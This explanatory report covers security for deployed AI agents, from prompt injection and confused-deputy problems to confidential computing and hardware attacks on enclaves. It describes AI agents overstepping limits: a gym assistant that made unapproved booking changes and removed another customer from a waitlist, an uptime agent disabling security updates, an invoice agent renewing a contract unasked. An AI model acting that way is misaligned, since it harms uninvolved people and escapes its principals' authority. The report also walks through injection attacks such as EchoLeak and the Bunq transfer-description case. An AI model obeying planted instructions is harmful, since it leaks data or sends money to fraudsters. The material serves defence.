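# Security architecture for deployed AI agents: protecting weights and data, identity, tools and actions

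## The parts of a deployed agent and the ways it can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and making calls to outside software to carry out a task with limited human intervention. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes agents at work in critical infrastructure and defence. An attacker can attack an agent in two ways. The first is to steal or alter its parts, which are the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its instructions and the data in its memory. The second is to leave those parts intact and misuse what the agent is allowed to do, such as sending mail or moving money.

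NIST, the US standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The definition appears in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked industry for advice on securing agents. NIST limited its questions to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots. The scaffolding is more commonly called the harness. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, defines the harness as the software layer that connects a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment.

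### One task from request to payment

In an invented example, a manufacturing company uses an accounts-payable agent. The agent reads suppliers' invoices from a mailbox, checks each one against the company's purchase orders, and submits payment for those that match. On Monday a clerk types a request to pay last week's invoices.

The clerk's request goes to the harness, which combines it with the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deployed the agent), descriptions of the available tools, and any notes the agent saved on earlier days. The harness sends the resulting text, called the context, to the model, which may run in another company's data centre. The model returns text that includes a tool call, a structured request for outside software to read, compute or change something. Here, the tool call names a mailbox-reading tool, a folder and a range of dates.

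The harness passes the call to a mail connector. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets agents discover and call tools that servers offer. The connector logs in with a stored credential and returns eleven emails. The harness adds them to the context, so the suppliers' words are now in the same stream of text as the clerk's. The model's next call looks up a purchase order. The record shows €8,200 for steel brackets and the invoice matches, so the model generates a third call, to the payment tool, with a name, an account number and a sum. The payment system checks the credential sent with the call, and the bank moves the money.

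The model only produced text, which other software turned into a bank transfer. An attacker who can influence that text could therefore cause a transfer without breaking into anything.

Researchers divide this loop in slightly different ways. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) uses five layers: perception, planning, memory, action, and coordination with other agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) has six components because it lists the underlying model and the runtime infrastructure separately. Both keep tool execution separate from planning. A bad plan is only text until a tool acts on it, and some tool actions are irreversible.

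### What there is to steal and what there is to misuse

Some of the agent's assets should stay secret or unaltered. The weights are the most valuable to the company that trained the model. The system prompt may hold approval thresholds that a fraudster would like to know. The user data here consists of invoices, contracts and suppliers' bank details. Memory includes the agent's saved notes and the KV cache, the intermediate values that a model keeps for text it has already processed. The credentials for the mailbox and the payment system also belong in this group. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that agents gather all this in one place, which makes them attractive targets.

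Integrity is easy to overlook next to secrecy. If someone plants a false note in the agent's memory ("this supplier now bills through a new account"), nothing leaks and no harm occurs that day. Chu says such attacks are difficult to deal with because the note is planted through an ordinary memory write and causes harm through an ordinary memory read, possibly weeks later, and no single session contains evidence of both.

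The agent's authority is a different kind of asset. It consists of the identity the agent uses with the payment system, the permissions the finance department delegated to it, the tools it can call, and the effects it can complete. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before an independent decision is required. For the invoice agent, this is a settled transfer to the wrong account. For an agent that only reads customer files and drafts replies, OpenAI counts reading the files as an effect too, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

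Credentials belong on both lists. A stolen payment token is a leaked secret, and whoever holds it can also pay themselves without involving the agent. Otherwise the two lists are largely separate. An attacker can copy the weights without taking the company's money, or empty its account without learning any secrets.

### Four adversaries

Forough and colleagues sort attackers by how much of the system they control.

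The outsider controls only content that the agent will read. They attack through prompt injection, hiding instructions in that content which the agent then follows as if they came from its user. For example, someone posing as a supplier might add a line to an invoice saying that the bank details have changed and that the purchase-order check does not apply this month.

Attacks through the data an agent reads work in practice. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested the assistant inside a European bank's app. They sent €0.02 to a customer account and put instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the field, and its reply could become a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. This is a security vendor's account of its own engagement, and the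 attack was a proof of concept in which no customer lost money. EchoLeak, a flaw found in 2025, affected Microsoft Copilot, a widely used product. According to Forough and colleagues, a single malicious email could make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

This happens because the harness puts text from the developer, the user and strangers into one context, with no syntactic mark to help the model tell a legitimate instruction from a planted one. Chu calls the result principal trust inversion. Authority is supposed to run from developer to operator to user to environment, but most agents treat tool output as reliable even though it comes from the environment, the least trusted source. In his abstract, Chu attributes every surveyed attack on the tool layer to this inversion, but in a figure caption he attributes only most of them to it. The weaker claim seems safer,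 since one person coded all the attacks.

A co-tenant is another customer whose workload runs on the same physical machine, as is normal in a cloud. Co-tenants cannot read each other's memory directly, but they can try to infer its contents from side channels such as cache timing, or look for data left in shared hardware. Forough and colleagues cite the LeftoverLocals vulnerability, which let one tenant reconstruct another's whole conversation from KV cache data left in shared graphics memory. In the invoice example, that conversation would contain suppliers' account numbers.

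The infrastructure operator controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones. The operator can read and change unprotected memory, intercept unencrypted traffic and copy stored snapshots. An intruder who takes over the cloud provider's management systems gets the same powers, so the risk remains even if the company trusts its provider. Such an intruder could copy the weights or the payment credential, or alter the purchase-order system's reply on its way to the model. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of memory, are designed to protect against an adversary with these powers.

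A compromised agent or tool can do harm from inside the workflow because the other parts already rely on it. It can forge messages, put false entries into shared memory, or return wrong answers. For example, if an attacker controls the purchase-order lookup, it can return a forged order that matches a forged invoice, and the agent will find that the two match and pay. Attackers may get a malicious tool into a workflow by publishing it under a name close to that of a legitimate one, which the Australian Signals Directorate calls squatting. One of the real incidents Chu lists involved a malicious MCP tool for the Postmark mail service that leaked messages by blind carbon copy.

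Forough and colleagues present these four in order of increasing strength. The order mostly makes sense as a ranking of technical privilege, but it is a poor guide to expected losses. The outsider, ranked weakest, needs only an email address to send text to an agent that can pay invoices, while a co-tenant with much better access to the machine may obtain only fragments of a conversation.

### Harm with no attacker

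An agent can also exceed its task without any interference. NIST lists this among the risks particular to agents, alongside adversarial attacks and deliberately planted backdoors. It says an uncompromised model may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, for instance through specification gaming, where the model satisfies the literal wording of an objective but defeats its purpose. In the joint guidance's example, an agent that has to maximise a server's uptime disables security updates because they require a reboot.

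The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), relying on a report by ABC News, describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant's user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The account is second-hand and gives few technical details, but the customer who was harmed had no involvement with the assistant or its user, and a search for malicious input would have found nothing.

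### The confused deputy, and what a credential proves

One of these problems is the confused deputy, a component that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, a short paper based on what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users there ran a shared compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain the attack. The compiler kept a billing file that it could write to but ordinary users could not. A user named the billing file as the debugging file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

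Every check in that story returned the correct result. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and the check could not determine which authority the compiler was using.

An agent with a payment credential is in the same position whenever a prompt injection succeeds. A deputy can also be confused without any hidden text. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an employee outside the privileged IT group openly asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the employee does not.

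A valid credential establishes which software is calling and what that software may do in general, but it does not show that anyone authorised a particular action. It cannot show, for instance, whether a payment to a particular account belongs to the task the agent was given. In an OpenAI example that involves no attacker, an invoice agent notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, but renewal means signing a contract, and nobody had asked the agent to make new commitments for the company.

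Forough and colleagues argue that this separates agents from conventional cloud services, where one program calls another through a typed interface with a credential that specifies the permitted operations. What an agent is allowed to do depends largely on the wording of the system prompt, the request and the conversation so far. The problem grows when agents delegate. If the invoice agent hands supplier queries to a second agent, which then calls a tool, the clerk's original intention is passed on only as prose, which can be misread or rewritten at each step. Forough and colleagues write that no standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within what the user first allowed. Audit logs may not help much either. In the joint guidance's procurement scenario, an attacker who has compromised a minor tool approves payments under the trusted agent's identity, and the log looks normal.

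Sources differ on how new these security problems are. The six agencies insist that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and belong within existing security frameworks, while Forough and colleagues want a distinct threat model. The organisations that answered NIST's request took a position in between. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among them that established principles still apply but need adapting. The disagreement seems smaller than the wording suggests, because stolen tokens and careless permissions are old problems, and the new ones arise where a model turns text from several parties into one decision.

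### Who runs which part

The agent's parts rarely belong to one organisation, and how they are divided depends mainly on who hosts the harness. The table follows the arrangements OpenAI describes.

| Where the harness runs | What the enterprise controls | What the model provider or platform controls |
|---|---|---|
| With the enterprise | Harness, runtime, credentials, access controls | The model service, which processes whatever data the harness sends |
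| With the model provider or another platform | Who may invoke the agent, which data and systems it reaches, what authority it holds, when a person must approve | Harness, infrastructure, separation between customers, protection of any credentials it stores |
| Outside, with tools inside the enterprise (hybrid) | Connectors and execution gateways in its own network | The remote harness, if the platform operates it, and the model service |

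If the manufacturer runs the invoice agent's harness on its own server but calls a remote model, every invoice in the context still goes to the model provider. If it uses a platform that buys model access from another company, the invoices pass through two outside companies, and one of them may hold the payment credential. Who counts as the "infrastructure operator" therefore depends on the arrangement, and a mixed one can have several. The weights usually stay with the model provider, so the provider is the first to lose if they are stolen, but a fraudulent transfer comes out of the manufacturer's account wherever the harness runs.

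OpenAI leaves responsibility for the outcome with the person or organisation that deployed the agent. It sells both models and agent platforms, so it has an interest in how responsibility is divided. But its position is hard to dispute, at least for the invoice agent's authority, because the finance department granted the power to pay and no provider can know which payments the department intended.

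## How confidential computing protects weights and data

Companies that host models routinely encrypt the weights on disk and their customers' traffic on the network. Neither measure protects the weights or data while the model is running, because the processor needs them unencrypted. To answer the clerk's request about last week's invoices, the server must hold the weights, the invoices and the answer unencrypted in its memory. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, starts from this requirement.

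The infrastructure operator can read that memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also lists other tenants with enough privilege and people with physical access among those who can read it. A cloud provider can offer contracts and certifications as assurance that none of them will, but the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body that promotes the technology, told the UK government that these give customers no cryptographic proof of what happens at runtime.

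Confidential computing protects weights and data by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware isolates the TEE's memory, switches off debugging features that could expose its contents, and signs a statement of which code is running. Producing and checking that statement, a process called attestation, lets a remote party decide whether to send the machine a secret.

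### One protected inference, step by step

Suppose the model provider rents servers from a cloud company, and the manufacturer's invoice agent calls the model there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the model provider the model owner, the cloud company the service provider, and the manufacturer the data owner. They assume in their design that none of the three trusts the other two.

Before any server starts, the model owner encrypts the weights, which can then be kept in ordinary cloud storage. The owner stores the key in a key management system (KMS), a service that holds keys and decrypts only for callers that its policy allows. Someone also builds the enclave program, which will load and run the model inside the TEE. This program contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer it. The builder computes hashes of the program, called measurements, which later checks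 use as the expected values.

In measured boot, the hardware hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the boot process up to the enclave program. Altered software produces a different hash, but measured boot does not stop it from starting.

The hardware puts the measurements into an attestation report and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated, and the matching private key stays in protected memory. A server with a graphics processor (GPU) needs a second report. On the machine that Asad and Grunseid tested, an Intel report covers the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report covers the GPU.

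The enclave sends its report to the KMS, which checks that the signature traces back to a real manufacturer and that the measurements match the expected values. Forough and colleagues say a verifier should also confirm the firmware version and patch level. The report must be fresh, or an attacker could replay an old one. If any check fails, the KMS withholds the key to the weights. If they all pass, it encrypts that key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The cloud company's software relays the encrypted key but cannot read it.

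The enclave now copies the encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them. The GPU is a separate device, so the processor encrypts the weights again before sending them, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival. They stay in the GPU's memory for later requests.

The manufacturer's harness can now connect. It requests the attestation report, makes the same comparison as the KMS did, and encrypts the clerk's request and the invoices with the enclave's public key, so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The enclave encrypts the model's answer, and the harness decrypts it. If the answer is a call to the payment tool, nothing in this procedure has checked whether the payment is correct, and an invoice with planted instructions passes through the enclave in the same way as a legitimate one.

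In some systems, including a variant that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the customer's encryption ends when the data reaches the service provider, which then passes the plain text to the enclave. This protects the weights from the cloud company, but not the invoices. A customer who hears that a model "runs in an enclave" should therefore ask where the data is decrypted.

### What each party still has to trust

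All three parties depend on the chip manufacturers to design the hardware and keep the report-signing keys secret.

They also depend on the enclave program. Attestation proves that a program with a certain hash is running, but not that the program is safe. An enclave that logged every prompt would pass attestation if the logging version were the expected one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the source code. An audit is not enough if one party compiles the program alone, because that party could add something that is not in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and the parties compare the results. Without this or an equivalent check, the manufacturer has to trust someone's claim that the enclave does not copy its invoices.

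The KMS can be a weak point that is easy to overlook. In one of the paper's examples, the model owner keeps the encrypted weights and the KMS in one Amazon cloud account, and an attacker takes over the administrator's login. The attacker edits the KMS policy to grant themselves access and decrypts the weights without attacking the TEE. The model owner can instead run a KMS on its own machine, but it is hard to build one securely and validate attestation reports correctly. A third option is to run the KMS inside the TEE so that the key never leaves protected memory, but this is awkward in some current enclaves because they have no persistent storage.

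If the model owner retires an enclave program because of a security hole but forgets to remove its measurement from the KMS policy, an attacker can still start the old version, pass attestation, and use the hole to get at the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

### What lies inside the boundary

TEEs differ mainly in how much software they enclose. The narrowest design in common use is Intel SGX, which protects a single process. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran language models in SGX using Gramine, a small library that stands in for an operating system. This kept Linux outside the protected boundary, but Gramine does not fully support every system call, which caused problems for complex software.

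Confidential virtual machines enclose a complete guest operating system and everything on it. Existing software can therefore run with little change, which is why Chrapek and colleagues found Intel TDX much easier to use than SGX. But every service in the guest must then be trusted, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

| Platform | What lies inside the boundary | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
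| Intel SGX | One process and its supporting library | Awkward for complex software; very slow across two processor sockets |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine, including its operating system | More software to trust; users must encrypt the disk themselves |
| Arm CCA | A confidential virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm | Available only on newer Arm platforms |
| NVIDIA H100 | The GPU's memory and computation, joined to a TEE on the host processor | GPU memory is not encrypted; direct links between GPUs are unprotected |
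| NVIDIA Blackwell (B100, B200) | The same, plus encrypted links between GPUs | Direct transfers between machines do not work in confidential mode |

The H100 isolates its memory from the host, so a hypervisor cannot read it directly, but the data in that memory is not encrypted, as it would be in a CPU's TEE. A model too large for one H100 has to exchange data between GPUs through the host, which is slow. Chrapek and colleagues say that the Blackwell generation fixes both problems. Asad and Grunseid measured the encrypted links on B200s, but they assumed the security guarantee without testing it.

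Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) inside the boundary. In the first, the accelerator has its own TEE. Ideally, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the host processor forwards data it cannot read. Otherwise, the host processor also has a TEE, where it decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. The walk-through above follows the version with a host TEE, which NVIDIA's confidential GPUs require.

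The second way is for accelerators without such features. Either the processor or hypervisor ensures that only the TEE can reach the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine counts as the TEE and the accelerator belongs to it. Data then travels to the accelerator unencrypted. According to the paper, this approach "is not airtight" and needs further protections on the accelerator, such as isolation and disabled debugging. It may still appeal to companies with older hardware, since Chrapek and colleagues report that NVIDIA's confidential mode is not available on earlier GPUs such as the A100.

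The connection between processor and GPU should improve. Intel's white paper on confidential AI describes the current method, in which software copies data through shared buffers, as a stepping stone. It presents Intel's TDX Connect as a secure hardware channel to accelerators from any vendor, but Asad and Grunseid say the support TDX Connect needs was not yet shipping on the system they tested.

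### What the protection costs

Published figures for the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. Besides the two studies already mentioned, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured two models on a rented Google Cloud server. In the table, a token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, roughly a short word.

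| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor socket, SGX | Llama2 7B, 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | 4.8–6.2% overhead |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor socket, TDX | Same | 5.5–10.7% overhead |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% less throughput |
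| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with TDX, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with TDX, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s with TDX, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | About 3% less throughput |

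Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the gap by the slower, confidential speed. The table divides it by the normal speed, which is more usual. In their tests, confidential mode also made users wait 22% longer for the first token with the smaller model and 28% longer with the larger one. The larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it. A company that tests only under light load could therefore buy too few servers.

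The B200 results explain much of the spread. A GPU receives its work as a stream of small commands, and in confidential mode each command passes through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 3.45 microseconds per command in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so the channel alone should add a little over 2 milliseconds per step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.51.

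Software can avoid most of this by recording many commands and submitting them as one. Confidential mode also forces the GPU to wait while it copies each new token back to the processor, which accounts for the 34–39% loss in the table. Moving the copy to a separate worker lets computation continue. These patches were not yet standard in the serving software that Asad and Grunseid tested, so a company that switches on confidential mode without them may see the higher loss at first.

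When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them causes a performance loss that software cannot remove, mostly while the model processes its input. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs with a 1,024-token input, the loss was 14.4% when the model generated 256 tokens and about 1% when it generated 2,048. Agents like the invoice agent, which reads eleven emails and returns a short tool call, are closer to the 256-token case.

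Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and have a commercial reason to report low overhead. But they compared both modes on the same machine with the same disks, and they published the unfavourable figures as well. They did not measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start a confidential virtual machine. Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU timers and profiling, because these could leak information, so operators have fewer ways to diagnose a slow system.

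For small models, a CPU alone can be cheaper than a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues, whose work Intel supported, calculated that confidential GPUs cost up to twice as much per token for Llama2 7B when few requests were batched together. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128. Models that need two processor sockets have much higher overheads, at 12–24% under TDX and up to 230% under SGX.

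### Its place among other protections for weights

A TEE is one of several ways to protect weights. Owners can also embed watermarks in a model, but these only help prove a theft after it has happened. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, so in principle nobody would need to trust the server, but Chrapek and colleagues put its overhead at up to 10,000 times, which rules it out for language models.

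RAND, a US research institute, set out a fuller scheme in a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, the report defines five security levels, and the top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be dangerous. They should withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. For both levels RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, under three conditions:

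- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the TEE and stay there.
- The code inside must be fixed in advance, audited and signed.

The second condition effectively requires that the KMS be able to run inside the TEE. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team that searches for unknown vulnerabilities in the components that protect the weights, including the TEE.

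At these levels, the weights may need to be unreadable even to the model owner, starting from the first training run. Otherwise an attacker could bypass the inference servers and steal the unencrypted copy left over from training. Asad and Grunseid trained models confidentially on eight GPUs with a slowdown of about 10–13% in the recommended settings. Larger training runs use many machines and rely on direct GPU-to-network transfers. Confidential mode blocks these transfers, so data has to pass through the host processors. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second for this kind of traffic on H100 instances, compared with 40 normally. Confidential training of a very large model therefore looks much harder than confidential inference.

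Some ways of stealing a model bypass the TEE. An attacker can send many queries and use the answers to train a copy. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that nobody can fully prevent this and recommends rate limits and monitoring. Copying a model this way is slow and imperfect, whereas a memory dump gives an exact copy. A thief can also steal encrypted weights and store them until the key leaks or the encryption becomes breakable.

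### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly used side channels and other flaws to break TEEs. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp (2023), the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD SEV-SNP, and TDXdown and Heckler (2024), which affected Intel TDX. The most worrying entry for protecting weights is HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

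*TDXRay* (2026) describes a newer attack on Intel TDX that runs entirely in software on the host. The attacker is either a cloud operator who controls the kernel and hypervisor or someone who has compromised that operator, and TDX is designed to exclude both. In November 2025 the researchers notified Intel and several companies whose private AI services depend on such hardware, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple and Google.

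Three other attacks in autumn 2025 required physical access to the server. The first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, broke Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, according to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explained that the weaknesses affected servers with older DDR4 memory. In one case, AMD's security processor certified a virtual machine with a backdoor as genuine. Keysight considered newer DDR5 servers and Intel TDX not directly affected.

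Within a week, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5 servers and does affect TDX. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs less than $1,000. The attacker has to install a small device at a memory slot and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), must also compromise the operating system's kernel. A dishonest cloud operator could do both. A remote intruder might compromise the kernel but would need an accomplice to install the device.

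The damage can extend beyond the data on one server, because the researchers also extracted the attestation keys that sign the reports, in some cases from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. Someone who has one of these keys can produce a valid report for the expected enclave while running different software. The report would pass the KMS's signature and measurement checks, and the KMS would release the key to the weights. The manufacturer's harness could also accept such a report and send its invoices to an unprotected machine. NVIDIA's GPUs are affected indirectly. Although the attack targets the processor's memory, SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys allow attackers to run AI workloads with no TEE protection.

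The processor makers do not plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and SC Media reports that Intel does not intend to issue mitigations either. AMD's position matches its published threat model, but a RAND guide to AI security, in its appendix *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". TEE.fail disproves that claim for the processors it affects. A server with SEV-SNP or TDX therefore needs some other physical protection to meet RAND's condition for SL4 and SL5.

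A further defence is to guard the building and keep a list of approved machines, so that the KMS rejects reports, even valid ones, from any other server. This would make a key stolen from an unrelated server much less useful. But if the servers are in a cloud company's data centre, the model owner has to trust that company's guards and technicians, and confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

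## What confidential computing leaves unprotected in an agent

Suppose none of these hardware attacks existed and the manufacturer ran its whole invoice agent, including the harness, in a flawless TEE. Before releasing the payment credential, the finance department checks the attestation report and confirms that the hashes match the approved harness, model and system prompt. A fraudster then emails an invoice with a hidden instruction to send all suppliers' bank details to an outside address. The model reads the instruction and generates a call to the mail tool. The harness executes the call, sending the bank details out over an encrypted connection.

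A new attestation report at that moment would show the same hashes as the first, because the program has not changed and the email is data that arrived after the measurement. Hashing the email as well would prove which email the agent read, but not whether the agent should have obeyed it. That depends on what the clerk asked for and what the finance department authorised, whereas attestation only shows which code is running.

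An auditor who reads the code of ordinary payment software can largely predict which payments it will make, but an agent running the same code can pay or refuse depending on one sentence in an email. Mishra (2026), a product manager at the cloud software company Nutanix, summarized the problem in the talk *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind*: "The TEE protects bytes, not meaning." *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, makes a similar point about audit logs, which accurately record whatever an agent does but don't show that the intent behind it was legitimate.

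### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real case of this. Copilot answers questions by retrieving relevant material from a company's own data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of Aim Labs, the research team that discovered the flaw. Aim Labs calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", which the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) explains as tricking the AI into violating its trust boundary and leaking internal data.

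Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The case study reports no sign that anyone exploited it before the fix. The attacker did not need to alter Copilot's code or read the server's memory, so running Copilot in a TEE would not have prevented the leak.

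### Four differences from ordinary cloud services

Forough and colleagues compare agents with microservices, the small programs that make up many cloud applications. Compiled code determines what a microservice does next, and that code is separate from the data it processes. In an agent, the model selects which tool to call based on whatever is in its context. Signing messages does not help, because an authentic message can contain a malicious instruction.

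An agent's authority also depends partly on how its instructions are worded, and agents delegate tasks in natural language. The fourth difference is that agents accumulate conversation histories, retrieved documents and other sensitive material with no fixed limit, while most microservices keep little or nothing between requests.

A TEE helps most with the accumulated data, because it hides the agent's working memory from the infrastructure operator. But the operator may still be able to restart the agent from an old snapshot. An invoice agent restarted this way might lose its record of paying a bill and pay it again. Preventing this requires an additional mechanism, such as a counter that can only increase. For the other three differences, a TEE can confirm the code at each step but cannot check the meaning of the text.

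### The guarantees against each adversary

Forough and colleagues set out what confidential computing can and cannot guarantee against their four adversaries. The table condenses their comparison.

| Adversary | What confidential computing can help guarantee | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who controls content | Data inside the boundary stays hidden from the infrastructure operator | That the agent resists malicious content or follows a safe plan |
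| Co-tenant | Stronger isolation than an ordinary virtual machine, with partial protection against direct memory reads | Strong resistance to side channels, or concealment of metadata |
| Infrastructure operator | Secrecy of inputs, weights and memory; integrity of the measured code; partial protection of tool calls and messages | Truthful outside services, availability, or protection of data that has left the boundary |
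| Compromised agent or tool | Attested identity, authenticated channels, and protected shared memory between attested parties | An honest peer, or trust that carries over from one agent to the next |

The guarantee in the outsider's row is really a guarantee against the operator. Against the outsider's main weapon, prompt injection, confidential computing offers nothing.

Some of the remaining gaps come before and after the protected computation. If an attacker poisons the weights during training or fine-tuning, the reference hash is computed from the poisoned weights, so the model passes attestation and runs as the attacker intended. Catching this requires controls outside the TEE, such as records of how the model was fine-tuned. Protection also ends once the agent sends data to an outside service or an instruction to the bank.

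A tool can also return false information without anyone tampering with its software. If a dishonest employee enters a forged purchase order, an attested purchase-order server will return it over an authenticated channel.

Confidential computing does not protect availability. The operator can refuse to start the virtual machine, slow it down, or delay the attestation service. For an invoice agent, this may only mean late payments, but any safety check that runs in the same machine stops too. The operator can also observe metadata, such as which tool the agent calls, when it delegates, and how many rounds a task takes. This may reveal a good deal about a company's business even if every message is encrypted.

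### What software controls lack without hardware

The opposite argument is that software is vulnerable on somebody else's machine. The manufacturer could add a rule that the agent may send mail only to known suppliers, which would have stopped the theft of bank details described above. But if the rule runs as an ordinary program on a rented server, an administrator at the cloud company can edit it in memory.

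Bursell (2026), executive director of the Confidential Computing Consortium, argues in *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing* that on standard machines, whoever controls the infrastructure controls everything running on it, including the agent's identity and private keys. Even inside a company, a system administrator could gain the chief financial officer's authority by tampering with that officer's agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) adds that, without hardware attestation, an enterprise cannot verify that its audit logs reflect what actually ran.

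The argument is sound for this adversary, and it suggests three uses for TEEs in an agent: holding credentials, running the policy check, and attesting the servers that provide tools. Holding credentials is the simplest. A key management service can release the payment token only to an attested agent, so the operator never sees it, but a prompt-injected agent can still spend money with it.

### Running the policy check in a TEE

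*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that puts the agents and the policy check in one confidential virtual machine. It uses AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100. Agents run at the lowest of three privilege levels and have no direct network access. To call a tool or another agent, an agent must send its request to an orchestrator at a higher level, which checks it against a policy and either forwards it or returns an error. A policy can restrict which servers, functions and arguments an agent uses, limit the number of calls, or require the user's approval.

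A confidential virtual machine normally attests to one complete software image. Omega measures the model, the agent's code, the policies, the user's input and the result separately, so a user can verify which policy applied to a particular answer. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds and attesting the model took 15.6 seconds, so Omega stores these measurements and adds only the new ones for each request, which took about 0.2 seconds.

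To test the policies, Bodea and colleagues ran five types of attack, with 20 user prompts for each, on the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B. The policies reduced the attacks' success rate from 90–100%, depending on the type, to zero. In one attack, the injected text was an instruction to add 1,000 to a transfer of $125. Under the policy for this case, the user must confirm the transfer, so the result depends on the user noticing the wrong amount. The policies only partly restored the agent's usefulness. It made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use and 71.2% with malicious text in its context, which rose to 81% with the policy active.

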